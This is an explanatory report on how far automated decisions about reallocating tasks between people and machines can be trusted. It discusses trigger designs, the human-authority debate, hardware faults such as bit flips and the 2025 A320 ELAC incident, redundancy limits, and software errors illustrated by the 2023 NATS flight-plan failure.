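# Reliability limits of automated decision-making in adaptive automation: hardware faults, software errors, bad data and human oversight

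## How a computer comes to decide who does what

In adaptive automation, tasks move between a person and a machine while the system is running, according to criteria that its designers have set. For example, an autopilot might take over the flight path when the pilot has too much to do, or a control-room computer might hand a routine task back to an operator who has too little. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1970s, first for aircraft and later for ships, process plants and cars. Depending on the design, either the person or a computer decides when a task should change hands. A design that leaves this decision to a computer depends on the computer judging the moment correctly.

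### Fixed and adaptive allocation

Designers have traditionally divided work between people and machines once, before the system goes into service. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter that supplies much of this report's vocabulary, describes three ways of doing so. A designer can compare people and machines task by task and give each task to the better performer, as the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in a well-known 1951 list. The designer can also automate whatever technology allows and leave people the rest, or choose whichever is cheaper. In all three cases, the designer decides who does what without specifying when. A person who is better than the machine at a task in the morning may be worse at it after ten hours of work, or with twenty seconds left to finish.

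Inagaki gives the example of an airline cockpit. Lateral navigation keeps an aircraft on its track over the ground, and vertical navigation manages its height. Pilots usually handle both during take-off. In the climb they may keep the lateral task and automate the vertical one, and in cruise they often hand over both. During descent or landing they may take back either one. A designer who had to fix the allocation for the whole flight could automate neither task, only the lateral one, only the vertical one, or both, but each choice would be wrong for some part of an ordinary flight.

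A task can pass between machine and people during operation without the automation being adaptive. Inagaki imagines a crew who have set up an automatic landing on Runway 01 when the controller sends them to Runway 19 because of strong south winds. Runway 19 lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so they disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. The crew took over because the runway changed, not because a criterion concerning workload, performance or safety was met. If anything, the change made their work harder. Adaptive automation needs such a criterion and something that applies it from moment to moment.

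The idea came out of a 1974 University of Illinois project, sponsored by the US Air Force, to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit. Sometimes the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two courses conflicted. William Rouse, an engineer on the project, later recalled that this led the group to ask why a task should belong strictly to one of them when either could often do it acceptably. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* quotes his 1988 formulation, which limits the machine's help to moments when human performance needs support to meet the system's requirements.

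### Sharing, trading and the ten levels

A person and a computer can divide a function in two ways. When they share control, both work on it at the same time. Power steering adds to the driver's strength, a lane-keeping system eases the driver's work by supplying some of the steering torque, and cruise control manages the speed while the driver steers. When they trade control, only one of them is responsible for the function at any moment, and they switch from time to time, as with the two navigation tasks. Trading makes timing errors more serious, because a mistimed switch gives the whole function to a party that may not be ready for it.

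How much a computer does on its own is a separate matter, usually measured on a ten-step scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* for the remote control of underwater vehicles. The version below follows the simplified one Thomas Sheridan published in 1992, and the last column applies Inagaki's interpretation of who has final authority.

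| Level | What the computer does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Person |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Person |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Computer, unless the person vetoes in time |
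| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Computer |

The most important distinction for what follows is between levels 5 and 6. The person can stop the computer at both levels, but at level 5 the computer does nothing until the person answers, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. An attentive operator with a few seconds to spare may hardly notice the difference, but when an operator is too busy to answer, it determines whether the computer acts.

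A single system can also operate at several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level separately for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, known as TCAS, collects and analyses the positions of nearby aircraft automatically, but it only advises the pilot to climb or descend, which Inagaki places at level 4. Adaptive automation adds the decision to reallocate a task. The level of automation for that decision need not match the level for the task itself. A pilot who switches on an autopilot keeps full authority over the reallocation, even though the autopilot then works the controls without needing the pilot's approval. The problem Inagaki identifies arises when the computer has authority over the reallocation.

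### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger consists of a rule for when to reallocate tasks and the computing that applies the rule. Researchers sort triggers into three kinds according to what they respond to.

A critical-event trigger responds to something in the outside world or in the machine. Inagaki writes it roughly as this rule: *if the computer detects event E while a person is performing function F, then F passes to the automation*. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives the example of Aegis, the defence system on American warships. The ship's commander sets a small set of rules before combat. In one mode, an enemy aircraft at a specified range causes the system to prepare a missile, but an operator must still press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the same event causes the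 defences to act without the operator, because the time to react is too short. Researchers call a design that waits for approval "executive logic" (level 5) and one that does not "emergency logic" (level 7 or higher).

Critical-event triggers are the simplest to build, but they don't measure the operator's condition. The system treats the event as overload whether or not the operator is struggling.

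Measurement-based triggers are meant to address this by monitoring the person. Inagaki gives this example: *if the operator's estimated workload is below a set value, then function F passes from the automation to the person*. The measurement may be heart rate, pupil width, or performance on a secondary task. The NASA memorandum *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) describes laboratory systems that used brain-wave recordings to regulate subjects' engagement with a tracking task. Unlike an event rule, a measurement can track an individual through a changing situation. However, a performance measure detects a problem late, because performance has to decline first.

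The third kind uses a model of the operator, which has the advantage of being able to look ahead. One family of models compares the pilot's actions with stored scripts and plans to infer what the pilot intends. Another treats tasks as customers in a queue with the pilot as the only server. A third, multiple resource theory, predicts interference when two tasks draw on the same mental resource, for instance when both are verbal. A rule of this kind might read: *if the model predicts that the coming tasks will exceed the operator's capacity, then function F passes to the automation beforehand*. Parasuraman and his co-authors observe that such a trigger can be no better than the theory behind it, and that a complex cockpit may need many models. They also suggest combining methods, for example by having an event rule fire only when a measurement also supports the change.

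### From sensor to changed allocation

The event rule fires when the computer *detects* the event, and the workload rule fires on the *estimated* workload. No trigger responds directly to the actual condition. A chain of equipment and calculation, including the rule itself, connects the condition to the reallocation.

The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS), which helps keep airliners from flying into the ground, shows the whole chain from sensing to warning. Inagaki (2005) analyses it in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*. Sensors and other aircraft systems supply the height above the ground, the barometric altitude and the aircraft's position. The computer combines these data with a stored database of the world's terrain and airports to estimate the clearance ahead. Its rule compares that estimate with the terrain and triggers a caution about 40 to 60 seconds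 before a potential conflict and a warning about 20 to 30 seconds before. The system only alerts the pilot, who has to fly the escape.

A related system for combat aircraft, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS), also gives a "pull up" warning, but it can then take control from the pilot. If the pilot responds aggressively enough, the computer leaves the controls alone. If the pilot does not respond, the computer issues a command that transfers control to itself and flies the avoidance manoeuvre. Inagaki puts this at level 6.

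A fault at any link in the chain can make the result wrong even when every other link works as designed. If the altitude reading is too low, the estimate and the rule process it correctly, but the computer takes control of a safe aircraft. This is a false trigger, a reallocation made when the condition for it was absent. If the terrain database lacks a ridge, the same rule does not trigger a takeover as the aircraft flies toward it. This is a missed trigger, in which the condition was present but no reallocation followed. The pilot sees only the result of the chain and cannot tell a missed trigger from a normal flight.

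A workload rule involves the same chain of steps, but its estimate is much less reliable. Nobody can measure workload directly, so the designer can't check the estimate as reliably as surveyors can check and correct the database by measuring a ridge.

### Inagaki's reliability argument

Once someone has written the rules down, Inagaki notes, a computer could in principle run the reallocation with no human help. His first reason for doubting that it should is reliability. The argument takes only a few lines in the 2003 chapter, and its steps are these:

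1. The computer can fail. Its hardware may malfunction, its software may contain errors, or its data may be inappropriate.
2. If the computer nevertheless has the authority to decide on reallocations, operators may have to monitor it carefully all the time.
3. This monitoring burdens the operators in addition to their original tasks.

A main purpose of adaptive automation is to keep the operator's workload near a good level. Inagaki implies, but does not state, that a trigger that needs constant watching cancels some of the workload reduction it was meant to provide.

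Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, and Inagaki is right to qualify it with "may", because it depends on what people expect of the operator. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, Raja Parasuraman says that long periods of automation increase the demand to monitor *given that* the operator is expected to step in when the automation fails. Without that expectation, the operator has no burden to monitor, even though the automation still fails. The second premise also holds only if failures are serious enough to be worth catching and slow enough to catch. An occasional glance might be enough for a trigger whose mistakes cause a few seconds of inconvenience. If a wrong reallocation does its damage within a second, even an operator who watches constantly may react too late.

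There is a further difficulty with the second premise, and it strengthens the argument. To check whether the computer was right to move a task, the operator has to judge the same condition as the trigger. A pilot checking a terrain trigger, for example, must keep track of the terrain. Checking for missed triggers is harder still, because nothing happens to prompt the check. An operator who monitors this closely is nearly doing the computer's job, and one who can do so reliably has less need of the trigger. Measurement is needed to show how much work this adds in practice and how many failures it catches.

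Inagaki gives a second reason for hesitating, which does not depend on failure. According to the principle of human-centred automation, which he takes from Charles Billings and David Woods, the human operator must remain the final authority over the automation, including over when functions pass between human and computer. The principle is based on responsibility. Billings and Woods wrote in 1994 that adaptive automation, as it then stood, was a potentially serious threat to the authority that pilots need in order to answer for the safety of the flight. The two objections often appear together, but a perfect trigger would answer only the one about reliability and would still violate this principle.

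### Rouse's counter-argument

Rouse argued in 1988 that giving the operator, rather than the computer, the authority to call for help may not work. When people most need an aid, he wrote, they are likely to have "few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Somebody with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise the aid could probably manage the task with little or no help. He concluded that the aid would quite likely have to initiate changes in the level of aiding, since the need for aiding comes from the person's excess workload.

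Early laboratory work reported by Inagaki gives this some support. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993 that tired subjects doing several tasks at once became less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it. The following year, Harris and other colleagues suggested that human control of the switch might be less beneficial than computer control when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. But Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that subjects managed resources more efficiently when they started the automation themselves, and Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage in 1993 when the computer started it. These laboratory multitask experiments do not show that either arrangement is better in general, but the results that favour the computer come from the conditions Rouse had in mind, fatigue and sudden load.

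Most researchers nonetheless prefer to leave the decision to the human. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff that has not yet been peer reviewed, examined 123 sources. Of these, 111 discussed how to keep people involved when they work with automation, and most of the papers favoured letting the human decide when to invoke it. They overwhelmingly recommended levels 5 and 6. Yet on Inagaki's reading, the human stops being the final authority between those two levels. The review also left out research on driving, where operators have less training and often less time. Counting recommendations shows what researchers prefer, but it does not resolve Rouse's point about the overloaded operator.

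One compromise is to require consent except in emergencies. Parasuraman and colleagues report this approach from the Pilot's Associate, a US military programme for an intelligent cockpit assistant. Its planners envisaged the assistant acting without the pilot's consent only when a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. The exception is sensible, but if the pilot cannot recognise the emergency, an automatic trigger must do so, and it depends on the same chain of sensors, data and estimates.

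Inagaki's and Rouse's arguments both depend on how much attention the operator has to spare. If the operator has authority, using it takes attention, so the computer's help may come late or never at the moments it was designed for. Giving the computer authority means that the operator must supervise it in case it fails, but at those same moments the operator has no attention left. Inagaki called for experiments, simulations and probability models of particular decisions because he did not think general reasoning could settle the matter. These would compare the chance that the computer is wrong with the chance that the human is wrong or too slow.

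## Hardware faults and the limits of redundancy

Inagaki lists hardware faults first among the ways the computer can fail. Engineers' standard remedy is to install several computers that check one another. The protection this gives depends on the kind of fault and on whether the same cause can affect more than one computer.

### Faults that stop a computer and faults that mislead it

Engineers sort hardware faults by how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a burnt-out chip, stays until someone repairs it. An intermittent fault recurs at the same weak spot, such as a cracked solder joint that opens whenever the circuit board warms up. A transient fault is a single disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged, so a technician who tests the computer afterwards finds nothing wrong.

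For a trigger, what the computer does after a fault matters even more. If it stops, every later occasion for a reallocation becomes a missed trigger. But a stopped computer is easy to detect. Many systems include a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that restarts the computer or raises an alarm when the computer stops sending a regular signal. The operator then knows that the trigger is not working.

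A computer that keeps running but gives wrong answers may still signal its watchdog timer on time. The wrong output looks the same as correct output, and it can cause both false and missed triggers.

### How one bit reverses a decision

Radiation is one cause of transient faults, and it affects aircraft more than equipment on the ground. It acts in four steps:

1. A fast particle from the Sun or from a distant supernova hits the atmosphere and sets off a cascade of secondary particles, as ESA's *When the Sun disrupts flight* describes. Neutrons are among them. At an altitude of 12 km the flow of neutrons is about 300 times greater than at sea level, according to Science in School's *What does particle physics have to do with aviation safety?*
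2. A neutron enters a chip and collides with the nucleus of an atom. The collision releases charged fragments, which leave a trail of electric charge.
3. A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 as an electrical state. If enough of the charge collects there, the cell switches to the opposite state. Engineers call this a single-event upset, or a bit flip.
4. The computer reads the cell and calculates with the wrong value. The cell still works, and the next value that the computer writes there replaces the wrong one.

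Suppose a system like Auto-GCAS takes control when the estimated clearance above the terrain falls below 500 feet. (The numbers are invented.) The aircraft has 2,500 feet of clearance, which the computer stores in binary as 100111000100. The first digit stands for 2,048. If a particle turns it into a 0, the stored clearance becomes 452 feet and the computer takes control of a safe aircraft. The opposite flip turns a true clearance of 452 feet into 2,500 feet, and the computer does nothing while the aircraft flies towards the ground.

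Most flips would do no harm here. A flip of the last digit changes the clearance by one foot, and only a flip of the first of the twelve digits can bring 2,500 below 500. The computer also recalculates the clearance continually, so an error in it soon disappears. The limit of 500 feet is more vulnerable, because the computer may store it once and then only read it. If a flip adds 2,048 feet to the limit, the limit becomes 2,548 feet, and the rule keeps firing at 2,500 feet until something restores the correct value.

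The software engineer Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners do not use radiation-hardened chips because they are bigger, heavier and slower and need more power. Airliners do typically use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can find and repair a flipped bit, but this does not protect values held inside the processor. Software can also provide a defence. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. Such measures catch most of these errors, according to *When solar radiation grounds our planes* from ANSTO, Australia's nuclear science organisation, but chips generally become more sensitive to radiation as they get smaller and run at lower voltages.

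### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

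The suspect part was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of two on the A320 that move the surfaces controlling pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's service report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, adds that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs. The computer that failed was the kind of hardware on which a trigger for adaptive automation would run, and the aircraft carried a second one for the same job. The incident was not a failure of adaptive automation itself, because an ELAC does not decide whether the pilot or the autopilot should fly.

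Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) informed airlines that one version of the ELAC hardware, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran the L104 software standard. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same hardware was not vulnerable with earlier software, so Airbus told airlines to return both computers to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. The European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day.

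Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the action may have affected about 6,000 jets. By 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA counted 2,007 US-registered aircraft of the types covered, of which about 550 might need the change, at three hours of work each.

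The cause is much less certain than the remedy. Airbus announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data, but there was none that day. Ryden and Dyer (2025), of the Surrey Space Centre, noted in *Expert comment* that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude. The large solar event came on 11 November, when levels at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times normal. SIDC therefore considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the more plausible cause.

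Nobody can confirm a particle strike directly because the neutron leaves no trace, according to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*. Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and, by SIDC's account, ruled out everything except a bit flip. This is reasonable evidence for a bit flip, but the actual cause could be a scenario Airbus did not test.

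The official documents from 2026 are more cautious. The NTSB's preliminary report, published in January, lists a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. In July the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still lists an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. Neither document contains the word "radiation". The directive still bars L104 from the affected aircraft, but it now accepts approved later versions as well as L103+ and requires airlines to amend the flight manual.

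New software can make a computer more vulnerable to particle strikes because software determines whether the resulting error spreads. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, could see no clear way for new software to worsen the effects of a strike, except by removing protective code that an earlier version contained. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its designers did not keep triple copies of the critical data. Airbus's description of its update broadly fits this explanation. The update works by "rapid refreshing of the corrupted parameter", so that the wrong value has no time to affect the controls. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed L104 to protect against loss of control in flight.

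Designers cannot treat bit flips as freak events, because a fault that a pilot will probably never meet can be routine across a manufacturer's fleet. During the November storm, SIDC reports, errors in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate at that altitude is about 6. An aircraft with one kilobyte of unprotected critical data would then have a flip in that data about once every 170,000 flying hours, far longer than any airliner's working life. But about 3,000 A320s were in the air when Airbus announced the recall, according to the Reporter.gr news report *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. At the same rate, a flip would occur somewhere among them every two or three days. Memory chips differ and most flips are harmless, so the true figure could be very different.

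### Processors that miscalculate

A defect in the chip can also make a processor give wrong answers. When a computer produces a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Companies that run large data centres were well placed to notice it because they operate so many processors that rare defects turn up regularly.

Two reports in 2021 brought the problem to wide attention. In *Cores that don't count*, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described "mercurial" cores, calculating units within a processor that occasionally gave wrong results. They found a few per several thousand machines. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, reported finding hundreds of faulty processors in tests of hundreds of thousands of machines.

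One of the Facebook cases closely resembles a failed trigger. A program that unpacked compressed files first checked that each file's size was greater than zero. To calculate one file's size, it had to raise 1.1 to the power of 53 and drop the decimals, which gives 156. The rule and the input were correct, but one core miscalculated the result as 0. The program therefore treated the file as empty and skipped it, and the file went missing without an error message.

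Error-correcting memory would not have helped, because the number was already wrong when it was stored. A restart would not have helped either, because it clears a flipped bit but does not repair a defective core. A self-test finds such a core only if it includes a calculation and inputs that trigger the fault. These counts should not be applied to cockpits or control rooms, which use different chips and test them differently. They do show that a processor can pass its factory tests, run normally for most purposes and still get a particular calculation wrong.

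### Voting among three computers

The most direct way to catch a wrong answer is to calculate it more than once. Comparing the answers from two computers can show that they disagree, but not which is right. With three computers, a voter can pass on the answer that at least two of them share, so if a particle corrupts one, the other two outvote it. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy, and Daniels describes redundancy of this kind as the main protection against bit flips in aircraft systems.

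The benefit is easy to calculate if we assume that each computer gives the right answer with probability *R*, the computers fail independently, and the voter never fails. The vote is right in two cases.

- All three computers are right. The probability is *R* × *R* × *R*, or *R*³.
- Exactly two are right. Any one of the three could be the wrong one, so the probability is 3*R*²(1 − *R*).

Adding the two gives the reliability of the whole arrangement:

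*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³

For *R* = 0.99, this comes to 2.9403 − 1.9406, or about 0.9997. A single computer would be wrong once in 100 decisions, and the three together about once in 3,400.

For *R* = 0.4, the result is 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than one computer alone. Whenever *R* is below 0.5, two wrong computers are more likely than two right ones, so voting makes the system less reliable than a single computer. Computers are more reliable than this when they are installed, but on a long mission without maintenance, each one's chance of still working eventually drops below one half. From then on, a single computer would have been the better choice. Airliners avoid this because mechanics can replace a failed unit between flights.

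The formula assumes that the system fails if any two computers fail. When the computers are calculating a number, two faulty ones will often produce different wrong numbers, and the voter can at least detect that it has no majority. A trigger, however, usually gives a yes-or-no answer about whether to move a task. Two computers that are wrong about a yes-or-no question necessarily agree, and they outvote the one that is right.

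Designers can also change how many votes a reallocation needs. Suppose each of three computers has a 1% chance of a false trigger and a 1% chance of missing an emergency. If any one computer can reallocate the task, false triggers rise to about 3%, but the system misses only one emergency in a million. If all three must agree, false triggers fall to one in a million, but the system misses about 3% of emergencies. Requiring two out of three keeps both error rates at about 0.03%. The right choice depends on which mistake does more damage, and a designer who is worried about both will usually require two votes.

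### When one cause reaches all three

Independence is the weakest of the three assumptions. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent channels together or makes them all wrong in the same way, so voting among them cannot correct the failure.

Each computer still fails in 1% of decisions, but the calculation now treats a share of those failures as striking all three computers at once. The rest are independent, and the voting formula applies to them. The chance that the whole system fails is approximately the chance of a shared failure plus the chance the voting formula gives for independent failures.

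| Share of failures that strike all three | System failure from the shared cause | System failure from independent faults | Total | Improvement over one computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.000298 | 0.000298 | 34 times |
| 1% | 0.000100 | 0.000292 | 0.000392 | 26 times |
| 5% | 0.000500 | 0.000269 | 0.000769 | 13 times |
| 10% | 0.001000 | 0.000242 | 0.001242 | 8 times |

The shared cause produces more system failures than all the independent faults combined once it accounts for about 3% of each computer's failures. At 10%, it produces four-fifths of the system's failures.

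Adding more computers after that hardly helps. With five computers and a vote of three out of five, the independent part in the last row almost vanishes, but the total only falls from 0.00124 to 0.00101. If one failure in ten is shared, redundancy can never improve reliability more than tenfold, however many computers the designer adds. Better components don't raise this limit. If each computer fails a tenth as often and the shared portion stays at 10%, three computers are still only about ten times more reliable than one. Exceeding the limit requires finding and removing the shared causes.

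Some of these causes are physical. Three computers on one power supply all stop when it fails. Three in one equipment bay may overheat or get wet together. A single radiation particle normally upsets only one computer, but a solar storm raises the rate of upsets in all of them. If the chance of an upset in each computer rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the chance that two or more of the three suffer one rises a hundredfold, from 3 in 100 million to 3 in a million. An engineer who used the average rate for the year would underestimate the danger during the storm.

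The voter is another shared part, because every answer passes through it. The reliability of the whole system is therefore the reliability of the three computers multiplied by that of the voter. With a voter that works 99.99% of the time, the system in the first example fails in 0.04% of decisions instead of 0.03%. With a voter only as reliable as one of the computers, the system's reliability is 0.99 × 0.9997, or 0.9897, slightly below the 0.99 of a single computer. A voter is normally much simpler than the computers it compares, which makes it easier to build well, but someone still has to establish that it works.

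Finally, channels can all produce the same wrong answer while their own hardware works as designed, if they run the same faulty software or take their data from one faulty sensor. The A320 action also involved a weakness shared by redundant units. A particle would have struck only one ELAC, but Airbus had to change the software in both.

Voting removes most of the failures in which one computer disagrees with the others, and the disagreement can also trigger a warning. In the failures left for the operator to catch, the computers mostly agree, so the operator sees no fault light and either an ordinary reallocation or none at all.

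## Software errors and what testing cannot show

Software does not wear out, so if a program reassigns a task at the wrong moment, the error was normally there when the program went into service, and every computer running the same program has it too.

### Why a fixed fault looks like bad luck

Software either meets its specification, the document that states what it should do, or it doesn't, so in one sense it has no reliability to measure. Butler and Finelli make this point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They explain that failures still seem random because the program's inputs are unpredictable, even though the program itself is fixed. For example, a fault that matters only at one combination of height and speed stays hidden until an aircraft reaches that combination.

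If each input independently has a probability *p* of exposing a fault, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A trigger that checks its condition ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. If one input in a million exposes a fault, the trigger has about a 3.5% chance of failing in a given hour.

Restarting the computer clears a flipped bit but does not fix a software error. Majority voting among computers does not help either if they all run the same program, because they produce the same wrong answer.

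Engineers also cannot rely on a safety margin in software. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so a builder who is unsure of the load can use a stronger beam. In software, a correct result for one input does not guarantee a correct result for a nearby one, and a program that is right at 499 and 501 feet may be wrong at 500. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute software failures to "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than to an excess of some identifiable stress.

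### Coding errors and requirements errors

A hypothetical control-room rule has the computer take over the relief valve if the operator has not answered a high-pressure alarm within 30 seconds.

Suppose a program starts a timer at the first alarm, but the programmer forgot to make it reset when the operator answers. An hour later, a second alarm sounds. The timer is already far past 30 seconds, so the computer takes control of the valve at once, even though the operator is reaching for it. This is a coding error, because the rule is right but the program does not follow it. Testing would reveal the error only if the test included a second alarm.

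Even if the code is perfect, the requirement can be wrong. If the pressure becomes dangerous 20 seconds after a certain pump failure, the computer, which waits for 30 as instructed, acts too late. A requirement can also omit a case. If the operator answers the alarm and then collapses, the rule does not apply, and the computer never takes control of the valve.

Testers who compare the program with the rule will not find either of these requirements errors, because the rule also determines which answers they count as correct. Someone who knows about pumps or operators has to notice that the rule itself is inadequate.

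### The flight plan of 28 August 2023

Both kinds of error contributed to the failure that disrupted British air traffic on the August bank holiday of 2023. NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, uses a program called FPRSA-R to prepare airlines' flight plans for its controllers. The program picks out the part of each route that lies in UK airspace. In a busy hour it handles about 800 plans. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces what happened when one particular plan arrived at 08:32:

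1. The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and it complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints, the named points that mark out a route.
2. FPRSA-R found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit. It accepted only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected the first two candidates, because Eurocontrol had added them.
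3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match.
4. On this reading, the aircraft would leave UK airspace well before entering it. The program treated the result as a critical error, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers.
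5. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same.

All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review panel that the backup was mainly meant for failures in hardware and in connections to other systems.

Restarting did not help because the message switch that passed plans to FPRSA-R kept each one in its queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had finished with it. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the same plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again. According to NATS's own investigation report, engineers first restarted the software at 08:59 and moved on to the hardware shortly before noon. They contacted the supplier after about four hours. The supplier took roughly half an hour to find the remedy, which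 was to move the plan into a different queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

Meanwhile, staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand. The controllers' system held four hours of plans in reserve, but these became outdated as flights changed their routes and times, so the staff concentrated on correcting the data for aircraft already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then lowered the limit to 60, and to 30 from 13:00. It recorded no safety incidents. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

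FPRSA-R's error check worked like a critical-event trigger that moved a function from the computer to staff, although the system was not adaptive automation in the full sense because nobody had designed it to balance work between them. Staff could do less than a tenth of the work by hand. NATS told the panel that restoring even 80% of the capacity manually would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and that so much manual entry would introduce an unacceptable number of errors.

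The coding error was that the programmers left out a step described in a guide NATS had written for the supplier. The step would have made the program ignore a duplicate waypoint that came before the entry to UK airspace. NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, and the tests checked only the final output on large numbers of past and simulated flight plans. In its report, NATS argues that nobody could reasonably have predicted the combination of six attributes that caused the failure. The panel replied that NATS had identified the problem of duplicate waypoints and specified it to the supplier, so both companies should have checked that the code dealt with it. The panel's argument is stronger, because a tester could have gone through the guide and made up a flight plan to exercise each step without foreseeing this flight.

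The other error was in the design, which had the program shut down completely when a plan made no sense. A single plan therefore left people to process some 800 plans an hour. NATS argued that the program could not determine whether the problem was confined to one plan, and could not pass that plan to staff because the error prevented it from completing its checks. The panel still thought that the design should have allowed the plan to be isolated.

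New evidence then weakened NATS's defence. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found a check previously unknown to the company. That version would have detected that the result was invalid, sent that one flight plan for manual processing and continued processing the others. The supplier had substantially rewritten the program in 2021 for a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check, as the Civil Aviation Authority reports in an addendum to the review.

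### How much a clean record proves

By August 2023, FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million flight plans in almost five years without causing any delays. A short calculation shows that this record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *λ* failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*), where e is about 2.718. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

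e^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so *λt* = 3.0 (to one decimal place), and *λ* = 3/*t*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*t*, a run this long without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/*t* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Failure-free hours | Time needed with one computer | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 3 in 1,000 per hour |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 3 in 10,000 per hour |
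| 1 million | 114 years | 3 in a million per hour |
| 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1 in a billion per hour |

The last row gives the figure usually quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners. Even a system that just meets it has, by Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the testing time to 34 years, which is still far too long. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also finds the bound from testing too weak for avionics.

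Five years without a failure are consistent with FPRSA-R failing as often as three times in five years, or once every 20 months. Even that limit is too optimistic, because the software was rewritten in 2021 and the earlier years of service were with a different program. If the new version had entered service on the first day of 2021, its record still could not have ruled out a failure every 11 months.

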